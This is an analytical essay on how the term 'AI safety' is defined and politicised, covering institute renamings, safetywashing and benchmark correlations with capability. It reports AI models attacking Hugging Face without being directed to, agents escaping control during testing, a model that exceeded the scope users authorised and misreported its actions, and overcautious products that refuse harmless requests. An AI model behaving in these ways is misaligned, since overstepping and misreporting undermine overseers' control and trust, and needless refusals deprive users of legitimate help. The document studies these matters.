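Scientists and companies that adopted the word "nanotechnology" gained from excitement that others had created. Hostility can spread through a shared label in the same way. If "AI safety" covers biased software and offensive content as well as extinction, people who object to one of these concerns may come to oppose them all.

### The "woke AI" argument

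Some harms from AI divide political parties more than others. Almost nobody wants AI systems to help terrorists make a pathogen, but Americans disagree bitterly about which posts a company should remove and whether its software should promote diversity. When one term covers all of these, a politician who campaigns against content moderation has a reason to campaign against "AI safety" too. Work to keep AI from helping terrorists make pathogens then loses supporters it could have kept.

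An unnamed person who attended the White House advisory committee's panel in March 2024 warned that "AI safety" might become a synonym for "woke AI". The warning came soon after a public dispute over Google's Gemini model, which had depicted America's founding fathers as Black. Albergotti reports that advocates feared such incidents would hurt the whole AI safety movement. The pictures had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but once people treat decisions about which ethnicities an image generator shows as safety decisions, anyone who finds the results ridiculous can blame AI safety.

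Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, reacted in roughly this way. He called the "purposeful confusion of terms" absurd and said it benefited people obsessed with diversity programmes, who were very good at navigating bureaucracies. But he criticised only them, and thought it obvious that reducing existential risk was different from counting the headscarves in generated pictures of car mechanics. Supporters of a narrow definition hope for this reaction, in which a critic of one cause leaves the other alone.

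How much a contested issue damages a broad label depends on how people judge a label that covers several issues. Suppose a label covers four issues that each have 75% support among voters and a fifth that has 40%. If voters judge the label by the average, its support is 68%, and adding another popular issue raises it. If they judge it by its least popular part, its support is 40%, however many popular issues it also covers. The "woke AI" argument depends on the assumption that voters, or the politicians who want their votes, judge a label largely by its least popular part.

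### Paris and the two institutes

The warning seemed to come true on 11 February 2025, when US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the theme of the 2023 summit in Britain. The Journal reports that he also criticised the Biden administration as far too risk-averse and mocked the speech in which his predecessor, Kamala Harris, had defined AI safety broadly.

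In the same speech, Vance called for American AI systems to stay free of "ideological bias" and promised that the United States would never restrict its citizens' free speech, according to Fox News. Deseret News (2025) reports that he also described content moderation as "authoritarian censorship" and refused to sign the summit's final statement.

However, his complaint about safety itself was that "hand-wringing" would not win the future of AI and building would. That complaint applies equally to rules that cover only loss of control. Vance criticized the 2023 summit even though it had a narrow agenda focused on frontier AI.

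Three days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

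Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But the Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that outside specialists saw a pivot from "safety" towards "national security". One of them was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

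Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination. He also wrote that the government could not ignore possible risks from "the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them. Loss of control therefore remained a concern under the new name, though the press release had not mentioned it.

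The United States followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The new instructions left out privacy and workforce skills, which had been part of the institute's original mandate.

The two renamings are a rough test of the "woke AI" argument, because the American institute had a broad mandate and the British one, by Nelson's account, had a narrow one. Both dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other. If breadth had been the main cause, the British institute would have had less reason to change. But the cases are not independent. Fortune (2025) observed that Kyle's words on unleashing AI and growing the economy closely resembled Vance's, and a British government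 that wanted good relations with Washington might have dropped an unwelcome word whatever it meant.

The work the institutes kept may be more informative than their names. Both governments removed contested subjects but kept testing whether models can help with bioweapons. If hostility to work on bias spread freely to other work under the same label, it should have damaged that testing too. On this evidence, people who study bias have the most to fear from an attack on a broad term, since officials can cut their part and keep the rest.

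A law or an order is harder to divide. Chen notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with harms in housing, work and education and also set technical protocols for frontier models. Chen considered it smart politics to join the two camps in this way. President Trump revoked the whole order, including the frontier protocols, when he returned to office, and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he did not issue a fuller order for more than 16 months. An order on frontier models alone might have survived, but a president so opposed to regulating AI would probably have revoked that too.

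Looking back in 2026, Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology interests did weaponise the term, conflating "AI safety" with wokeness to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks this was easier because early safety work on language models had made racial and gender bias major targets. But he is not sure how well the tactic worked. He thinks it led to some rebranding as "AI security", but that confusion over the term has not harmed the discussion too badly. Krueger wants existential risk kept distinct and worked at the British institute, so he had reason to notice any serious damage.

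### Ng's objection to the word "safety"

Some critics dislike the word "safety" for reasons unrelated to wokeness. The computer scientist Andrew Ng welcomed Vance's speech and argued that people should talk about "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025), he compares AI to a laptop, which is safe or unsafe depending on how its owner uses it. He thinks the term "AI safety" wrongly implies that AI is like an aircraft, which is dangerous even with a skilled pilot if it is badly built.

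Ng wants to eliminate many present harms, including sexual deepfakes made without consent, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive applications. He rejects what he calls "science-fiction AI fears", and he blames the 2023 summit for slowing European development by discussing them. A narrow definition would therefore keep only the part of AI safety that he objects to.

Ng's comparison with the laptop is less plausible now than when he made it. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had chosen to use them for that. The incident is closer to his example of a badly built aircraft. It undermines his claim that the danger always lies in how people use the technology, though it does not show that "safety" is the best word.

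### Would a narrow term be safer?

Solana's reaction in 2024 suggested that critics of "woke AI" might tolerate work on extinction if it had its own name. But in September 2026, Trump attacked the fear of extinction itself, posting that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He was responding to calls for more government oversight from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Two days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development and citing the attack on Hugging Face.

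Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump grouped these warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had already called alarm about AI the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

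A concern can therefore become partisan without any link to diversity or content moderation. Sacks tied the fear of extinction to one party by pointing to the people who held it and their funders. No definition of AI safety can prevent that, because a definition sets what the field studies, not who its members used to work for. Separate names also didn't stop Trump from treating different causes as one. He complained of a single conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers", although opponents of data centres often care about water and electricity and have no view on machine takeover.

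A defender of the narrow definition could reply that years of association with "woke AI" had already led Trump's supporters to distrust any talk of AI risk. That may be part of the explanation, but the posts show little sign of hostility to "woke AI". The comparisons Basu reports are to climate change and to Trump's own legal and political troubles, and Trump's arguments were about China and about executives who wanted to regulate themselves into bankruptcy.

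Trump then softened his position. In early October, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal AI task force that he named the "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House the week before and said they had signed a voluntary accord. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and indicated he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. He added that he did not want rules that would leave the country far behind China.

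In eight weeks the president went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting some guardrails, but policy changed less than his tone did. The accord left companies to police themselves, and the task force's stated purpose was to keep America ahead in "super intelligence". Reuters noted that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept.

On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful managing. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) then quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". In Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), the same sentence has "globalist" in place of "robust". If he said "robust", he would be opposing strong domestic rules as well as international ones, which would take back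 much of what he had told CBS.

Trump's choice of words also shows how little control a field has over its vocabulary. People who feared extinction had used "superintelligence" for what they most wanted to prevent. He made "super intelligence" his preferred name for AI in general and used it as a boast. Campaigners against superintelligence in the United States have chosen the narrowest of targets, but they now use the same word as a presidential programme to promote it.

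### Harms that both parties care about

Nelson answered the "woke AI" argument by saying that many present harms are not partisan. She told Albergotti that the examples in Harris's speech, such as fraud against the elderly and damage to young people's mental health, all "have some bipartisan support". If so, a broad term also covers popular causes, which could help protect the unpopular ones.

Later events mostly support her. In 2025, senators from both parties voted down the proposed ban on state AI laws, and Republicans gave child protection as one of their reasons. The British institute expressly stopped working on bias but took on fraud and child sexual abuse. Both are present harms, and neither belongs in AI safety on a strict version of the Catastrophic Conception. The British government chose subjects by whether ministers were happy to defend them, not by whether the harms were present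 or catastrophic.

But Nelson's examples leave out bias and content moderation, the subjects of the warning. Her reply works well only if people judge a label by everything it covers, on balance, rather than by its most contested part. A broad definition would be safe from the "woke AI" charge only if it covered fraud and chatbots that harm children but excluded racial bias. Few supporters would accept that exclusion, and it would be hard to justify except as a political calculation.

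The list of contested harms also changes. In 2024, work on the gravest risks looked like the non-political part of AI safety, but two years later the president called the fear of extinction a hoax. Bias, meanwhile, has become somewhat less partisan. Krueger notes that later studies found language models to be biased against conservatives, which gave both parties a reason to care, and Vance's call for systems free of "ideological bias" is in effect a demand for work on bias. A definition that leaves out the harms contested in one year could still cover harms that become contested the next.

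Some opposition to the broad term comes from the left. Chen urges people who care about present harms to resist the "safety" label. He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of civil rights. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety and security" from lawless mobs. By Murakawa's account, this became a programme to modernise the police, which made it harder to challenge violence by the state. Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly produce audits and reporting requirements while companies go on collecting data and weakening workers. A narrower definition would not satisfy him, because it would exclude the harms he cares about most.

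### How much was due to the name?

Each of these events coincided with other changes, many of which could have produced the same result whatever "AI safety" meant.

| Event | Concern at issue | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | AI safety in general | A new US administration opposed to regulation |
| British renaming, February 2025 | Bias and freedom of speech | A government plan for growth through AI, and a new agreement with Anthropic |
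| Trump's "hoax" posts, September 2026 | Takeover and extinction | A cyberattack by AI models, executives' calls to slow down, and an election campaign |
| Trump's "guardrails" interview, November 2026 | AI risks in general | A voluntary accord with AI companies, and the end of the campaign |

The autumn of 2026 is the most useful period for separating these causes, because Trump spoke about AI several times in ten weeks. Nobody redefined "AI safety" between September and November, so the definition cannot explain why he softened. The accord, the election and AI's having become a political liability are all better explanations. His quarrel with Anthropic may also have made his September posts harsher. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

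It is more plausible that the name mattered in 2025. When the British government renamed its institute, it said the institute would avoid bias and freedom of speech, so it evidently thought "safety" suggested those topics. The name may therefore have lost the institute some goodwill, even though its programme was narrow. But the remedy took little effort, since ministers changed one word and said the work would go on as before.

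An experiment could measure the effect of the name much better than this record does. Researchers could describe the same policy, such as government testing of new models, as "AI safety", "AI security" or "responsible AI" to randomly assigned groups, and tell half of each group that the term also covers racial bias. If the extra information lowered Republicans' support for testing whether models help with bioweapons, that would be direct evidence for the "woke AI" argument. If it lowered support only for the work on bias, people would be making the same distinction the two governments made in 2025.

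## Can companies use a broad term to pass off product work as risk reduction?

Politicians have attacked the phrase "AI safety", but AI companies still have good reasons to use it. A company that sells a chatbot has to stop it from insulting customers, giving dangerous medical advice and forming unhealthy bonds with children. If that work counts as AI safety, the company can do what it would have done anyway and take credit for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Critics of the broad definition make three complaints about this, and each needs its own evidence.

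| Complaint | What supposedly happens | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Product safety takes staff, computing power and attention from work on catastrophic risk | Budgets and staff numbers for each kind of risk, before and after a change |
| False reassurance | Companies cite product safety as proof that they are responsible in general | A company answers a question about catastrophe with product measures, and people believe it |
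| Backlash | Users annoyed by overcautious products turn against all safety work | Annoyed users oppose, say, bioweapons testing more than similar users who are not annoyed |

A company could spend heavily on reducing catastrophic risk and still mislead people about how much risk remains. Users could also object to an overcautious chatbot even if its maker had never claimed to be protecting humanity.

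### The end of the Superalignment team

People most often cite OpenAI's Superalignment team as the case of displacement. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other research groups.

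Leike explained his resignation in public posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

Leike's account is good evidence that commercial products displaced research on catastrophic risk, but weak evidence that work on product safety did. He blamed the products themselves, and he said that societal impact deserved more effort, along with security, monitoring and alignment. A year earlier, Lazar and Nelson noted cuts that had reportedly fallen on teams dealing with current harms. Product development can displace both research on catastrophic risk and work on current harms, so the two may compete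 with each other less than critics assume.

A broad label could still make such a loss harder to see. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 40 of whom work on loss of control. It moves 20 of the 40 to product development and hires 35 people to improve age checks and content filters. The company can truthfully announce that its safety staff has grown by 15%, even though the number working on loss of control has halved. Outsiders noticed the end of the Superalignment team partly because the team had a specific purpose and came with a numerical promise.

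That promise may still be causing OpenAI trouble. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse it of putting up a façade of safety. One of their examples is an unfulfilled pledge to give safety research a larger share of OpenAI's computing power, which is probably the Superalignment promise.

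### How false reassurance does harm

"Safetywashing" means presenting work as a gain in safety when it reduces little or none of the risk in question. The word is based on "greenwashing", and the classic example of that is a hotel notice asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. Reusing towels saves water, but it also cuts the hotel's laundry bill, and guests may conclude that the hotel is environmentally responsible in general. An AI company could do something similar by picking whichever kind of safety is most convenient, by praising its safety team in interviews while giving the team little power, or by talking about safety when it means that its chatbot is polite.

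The harm comes from what people do once they believe the company. Researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk may take jobs at a company that is increasing it, and backers with the same aim may fund that company. Other people may neglect their own preparations because they think the company has the problem under control. The company then has less reason to do the difficult work, since it already has the reputation the work would have earned. Some evidence from food marketing suggests that reassuring labels sell products. In one American survey, claims about animal welfare and "natural" production made more than half of consumers more interested in buying meat, dairy products or eggs.

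Safetywashing is harder to prove than greenwashing. Anyone with access can measure a hotel's water use, but experts disagree about what would make an advanced AI system safe. A researcher might study the arguments for extinction risk, find them weak and decide in good faith to work on errors in medical software. That researcher is making AI safer and can honestly say so. If critics called this safetywashing, the word would become an insult for anyone whose priorities differ from theirs.

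We can judge a company more fairly by asking whether it answers a question about one risk with evidence about another. Alexis de Tocqueville compared an abstract word to a box with a false bottom, because people can put one idea in and take a different one out without anyone noticing. "Safety" works like this if a company uses it to mean lower rates of offensive output and its audience understands it to mean a lower chance of disaster.

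A narrow term can mislead people too. Some people who fear extinction think their own community was too easily placated when companies building ever more powerful systems set up existential safety teams. OpenAI's Superalignment team could be an example. It had the narrow purpose that critics of the broad definition want, and for ten months it gave people a reason to think the company was taking the problem seriously.

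The history of Fair Trade suggests that who controls a label may matter more than how broad it is. When large companies became involved, existing standards seem to have weakened and certificates with easy requirements multiplied. "AI safety" has no certifying body, so each company decides for itself what counts as safety work.

### What OpenAI puts under "safety"

OpenAI's website shows how much one company can put under the term "safety". Its *Safety* page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, six of which are labelled "Safety". The table shows five of the nine and some of the company's other posts from that autumn.

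| Subject of the post | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|
| Protections for teenagers | Safety |
| Disrupting deceptive operations that use AI | Safety |
| The Model Spec, which sets out how models should behave | Safety |
| A tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads | Safety |
| Detecting misalignment in frontier models | Security |
| A model that crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks | Safety and Security |
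| Limits on superintelligence | Company |

OpenAI's labels are a poor guide to the kind of risk a post addresses. It labels protections for teenagers "Safety" but work on detecting misaligned models "Security". Counting "Safety" posts to judge the company's effort on loss of control would therefore include some irrelevant work and miss some relevant work. But mixing these subjects on one page is not deceptive in itself, because the titles make clear what each post is about.

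OpenAI uses a narrower meaning of "safety" when it commits itself to act. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards. Silva and Oduro found that most developers' frameworks have no such trigger for discrimination. Companies can therefore describe a wide range of work as "safety" while binding themselves to act on a narrower set of risks.

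When the eight states sued, OpenAI replied that it was focused on product safety. The 2026 report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* quotes the company citing parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. This reply was at least relevant, because the suits mainly concern harm to users.

OpenAI has also answered concerns about loss of control directly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, covers containing models during research, testing their alignment before internal use and guarding against misuse after release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and now monitors every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four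 outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would check its alignment work and safeguards. None of these responses cites protections for teenagers as evidence that OpenAI can control its models.

California's lawsuit of November 2026 better illustrates why product safety can mislead. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. The attack on Hugging Face came from experimental models. It lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

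If these allegations are true, a customer could have used ChatGPT every day and found it careful and polite without learning anything about the danger from models still in testing. But California accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the testing itself, such as assurances that monitoring was robust and the test environments were secure, not of using its product work to hide the danger. A company can make misleading claims of that kind under any definition of AI safety.

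### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI recently gave up a product because of safety tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a next-generation model due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

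Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other tested how it reported its actions. Both matter for catastrophic risk, because a powerful enough system that exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions would be very hard to control.

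Cancelling a release costs far more than publishing a blog post, so this is evidence against the view that safety work at AI companies is only for show. It does not prove that OpenAI would sacrifice a profitable product to prevent a catastrophe, because customers would also have disliked a coding agent that changes files without permission and then misdescribes what it did. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that researchers had reason to think was dangerous. OpenAI also made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another public failure would have been especially damaging.

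The case weakens the complaint about displacement. OpenAI was testing whether a commercial product was fit for release, and those tests found behaviour relevant to loss of control. Staff who run such tests are doing product safety and catastrophic-risk work at the same time, so anyone counting how many people a company has "moved" from one to the other would have to decide how to classify them.

### Catastrophe as a distraction from product harms

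The states' lawsuits describe serious product harms, though critics who call product safety a public-relations exercise can make such harms seem trivial. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users and making them dependent. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so concern about these harms extends well beyond the people who usually campaign about biased software.

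No court has yet upheld these allegations, and OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. But the company faces many similar claims, including a suit Florida filed in June and dozens of private suits. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another suit, over harmful advice and a chatbot that is allegedly addictive to children. Work that prevented even a small share of such harms would be worth doing whether or not it reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

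The suits also suggest that a broad claim of safety can be a liability. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* explains that the states accuse OpenAI of breaking laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe. Florida's complaint begins with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", followed by the footnote "Not so", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A company that calls its product safe, without saying from what, lets prosecutors test that claim against every kind of harm. The eight states' suits are mostly about users, but they also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A company that said only that it had tested for help with bioweapons would have given the states much less to challenge.

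Harding and Kirk-Giannini see safetywashing as a danger of the narrow definition, because developers can talk about future catastrophes while resisting regulation. They find a similar loophole in the Engineering Conception, under which a company could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring theoretical or social research.

The incentive they describe is plausible. A company can make a promise about systems that do not exist yet without changing much today, while a rule on how chatbots treat children would require changes to a product that already makes money. Talk of machines escaping human control can also make a corporate failure seem outside anyone's control. The California Attorney General makes a related complaint about the Hugging Face attack. According to the state, OpenAI's statements and the press coverage evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the cause was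 the company's own decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

On 30 November 2026, with these suits pending, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The statement might lead readers to see OpenAI as responsible and pay less attention to the teenagers in the lawsuits, but its timing does not prove that OpenAI intended this, and the company was also offering protections for teenagers. To show that talk of catastrophe helped OpenAI resist regulation, a critic would need an example of the company using catastrophic risk to argue against a rule on harms like those in the lawsuits.

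The argument also depends on catastrophe being distant. Delaying a model or pausing its training costs companies money now, and California is asking a court for penalties and an injunction over loss of control that has already happened. As governments begin to enforce rules on the gravest risks, companies will find it harder to avoid regulation by talking about those risks.

### Christiano's warning about inoffensive products

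A company's account of safety can falsely reassure people who believe it, but Christiano was worried about people who believe it and dislike what they see. His warning, which prompted Casper's case for alliances, was about the word "alignment", which he used for the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He cared about this problem mainly because he put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%.

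Christiano thought applying alignment techniques to existing systems was useful, because those systems already do things their designers did not want. Experiments on them can ground research that later helps prevent an AI takeover. But he feared companies would use the techniques to make extremely conservative and inoffensive products and present them as alignment's great successes. Frustrated users might conclude that alignment just means making AI inoffensive, and this confusion could undermine efforts to stop AI from killing everyone.

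To avoid this, he separated the technique from the choices people make with it. Successful alignment would let each developer decide whether its system produces sexual content or comments on politics. As an alignment researcher, he did not want to push for or against any of those decisions, only to influence whether developers release systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

The usual reply is that the same training methods serve both purposes. People can compare a model's answers and train it to give more of those they prefer, whether they prefer politeness or honesty. Christiano accepted that the methods overlap, which is a good reason not to dismiss product work as useless. But the overlap does not answer his worry, because people who hate irritating chatbots have more reason to be suspicious of research on controllable ones if the same method produces both.

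One commenter thought the backlash had already begun, citing the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its maker, Stability AI, had delayed the release to remove sexual images from the training data and retrain the system. The filter apparently also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the new version seemed worse at drawing them. Users were angry, and some decided they would have to train their own models. The commenter knew of one person who had bought a machine with four powerful AI chips to do this, and had heard rumours of another.

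The example shows how an overcautious product can lead users to acquire the hardware and skills to make less cautious ones. If many users reacted like this, more people would be able to remove safeguards, including any that prevented serious misuse. But one machine and a rumour are very little evidence, and part of the anger was about a filter that worked badly. These users wanted a better image generator, and the commenter didn't report that they had come to oppose research on catastrophic risk.

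Another commenter unintentionally gave a more direct example, complaining that "alignment" had quietly turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics and asking whether anyone still cared about existential risk. Christiano had predicted this confusion. A reader replied that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness mattered more than political correctness. The complaint shows that the meaning had become confused, but it doesn't show that support had fallen, because the commenter wanted more attention to existential risk.

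A third commenter doubted that there would be a backlash if customers could choose among many AI systems that behave differently. The commenter thought people would object only if a few large companies controlled the market and all of them were too cautious, in which case it would be reasonable to worry about those companies' power. Christiano thought choice would reduce the anger but not remove it, because people often get upset about things that don't affect their own lives. He also thought that anyone who disliked the effects of AI should try to block the harmful uses, or AI development itself, rather than the research that reduces its risks.

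A narrower definition of "AI safety" would do little for users who see the word "safety" only when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. As a more practical remedy, one commenter on Christiano's post proposed that OpenAI state prominently in ChatGPT that raters it had selected shaped the model's behaviour. Users who disliked the result could then be angry with OpenAI rather than with the idea of steering an AI system.

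## Does a broad term mislead policymakers about how much risk remains?

Ministers and legislators rarely see the tests that researchers run on AI systems. They read summaries, such as a press release or an index of companies, and many of these use the word "safety". A policymaker who reads that AI safety has improved may conclude that the risk of catastrophe has fallen, but under a broad definition, safety can improve without that risk falling. A government that made this mistake might relax its rules or cut a budget while the risk of catastrophe was growing.

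### How an average can hide the gravest risk

Suppose a government rates its protection against each of five risks on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better. All five scores start at 40. A year later, four have risen to 80, but the score for loss of control has fallen to 30.

| Risk | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 40 | 80 |
| Fraud | 40 | 80 |
| Damage to users' mental health | 40 | 80 |
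| Help with bioweapons | 40 | 80 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 30 |
| **Average** | **40** | **70** |

The government can truthfully announce that its average AI safety score has risen from 40 to 70, even though its protection against the most serious of the five risks has got worse. The statement "most areas of AI safety improved this year" is also true of the table and can mislead in the same way.

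Giving the gravest risk more weight helps little unless the weight is very large. If loss of control carries a share *w* of the total weight and the other four areas divide the rest, the second year's score is 80(1 − *w*) + 30*w*, or 80 − 50*w*. That is above the first year's 40 whenever *w* is below 0.8, so the overall score would rise even if loss of control counted for three-quarters of it.

A narrow definition reduces the problem but does not remove it. If "safety" covered only the two catastrophic risks in the table, the average would still rise, from 40 to 55, because the bioweapons score rises by more than the loss-of-control score falls. An official would notice that fall only by looking at the loss-of-control score separately.

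### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

The example assumes that each score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks this for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. It examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, an organisation concerned with existential risk.

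They began with a table of language models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

Next, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. Each model's capabilities score was its value on that combination. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, while a very small version of Qwen-1.5 scored −7.56. The combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models, so a model that was good at one kind of task was usually good at the others too.

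Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation. This is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With four models, swapping the top two in one of the rankings gives 80%. They adjusted the safety benchmarks where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

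| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising smarter systems) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
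| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get round its rules | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with bioweapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college-admission tests correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them simply by training a bigger model.

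The bottom rows of the table show the problem from the averaging example in real models. Among these models, the more capable ones tended to do better on truthfulness and moral knowledge but worse on flattery and dangerous biological knowledge. A report that mentioned only truthfulness and moral knowledge would suggest that more capable models are safer in general.

Their results on calibration show how a gain in ability can be mistaken for a gain in safety. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Good calibration helps users judge when to trust the model. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always has confidence *c* and is right with frequency *p*, the part of the score for its chosen answers is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the calibration error, while the second depends only on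 how often the model is right.

A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.09, so the second model looks better calibrated only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with language models' accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation.

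Careful test-makers cannot always prevent others from presenting capability results as safety results. The bias benchmark BBQ tests for prejudice with ambiguous questions, and it includes questions with a clear right answer only as a comparison. Performance on the clear questions mostly follows capability (a correlation of 76.8%), but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented results on them as a safety metric.

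### What a correlation across past models can show

These correlations describe a particular set of models, and the history of those models may explain some of the correlations. A developer's newer models tend to be more capable than its older ones, and they may also have had more safety training because safety research has advanced. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if extra capability did nothing for safety. The negative correlation for bioweapons would also shrink or even change sign, without any change to the benchmark, if developers removed knowledge of pathogens from their largest models.

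Results from base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, partly answer this objection. Ren and colleagues found correlations of 69.7% for TruthfulQA, 64.2% for MT-Bench and −65.6% for sycophancy in these models. Safety training at the chat stage cannot explain those figures, though changes in the underlying data might. The team did not regard the correlations as permanent and recommended reassessing them regularly as training methods change.

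The improvement is still real when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better informed, whatever the cause. But it is a mistake to credit safety work for the improvement, or to assume that dangers that grow with capability have shrunk too.

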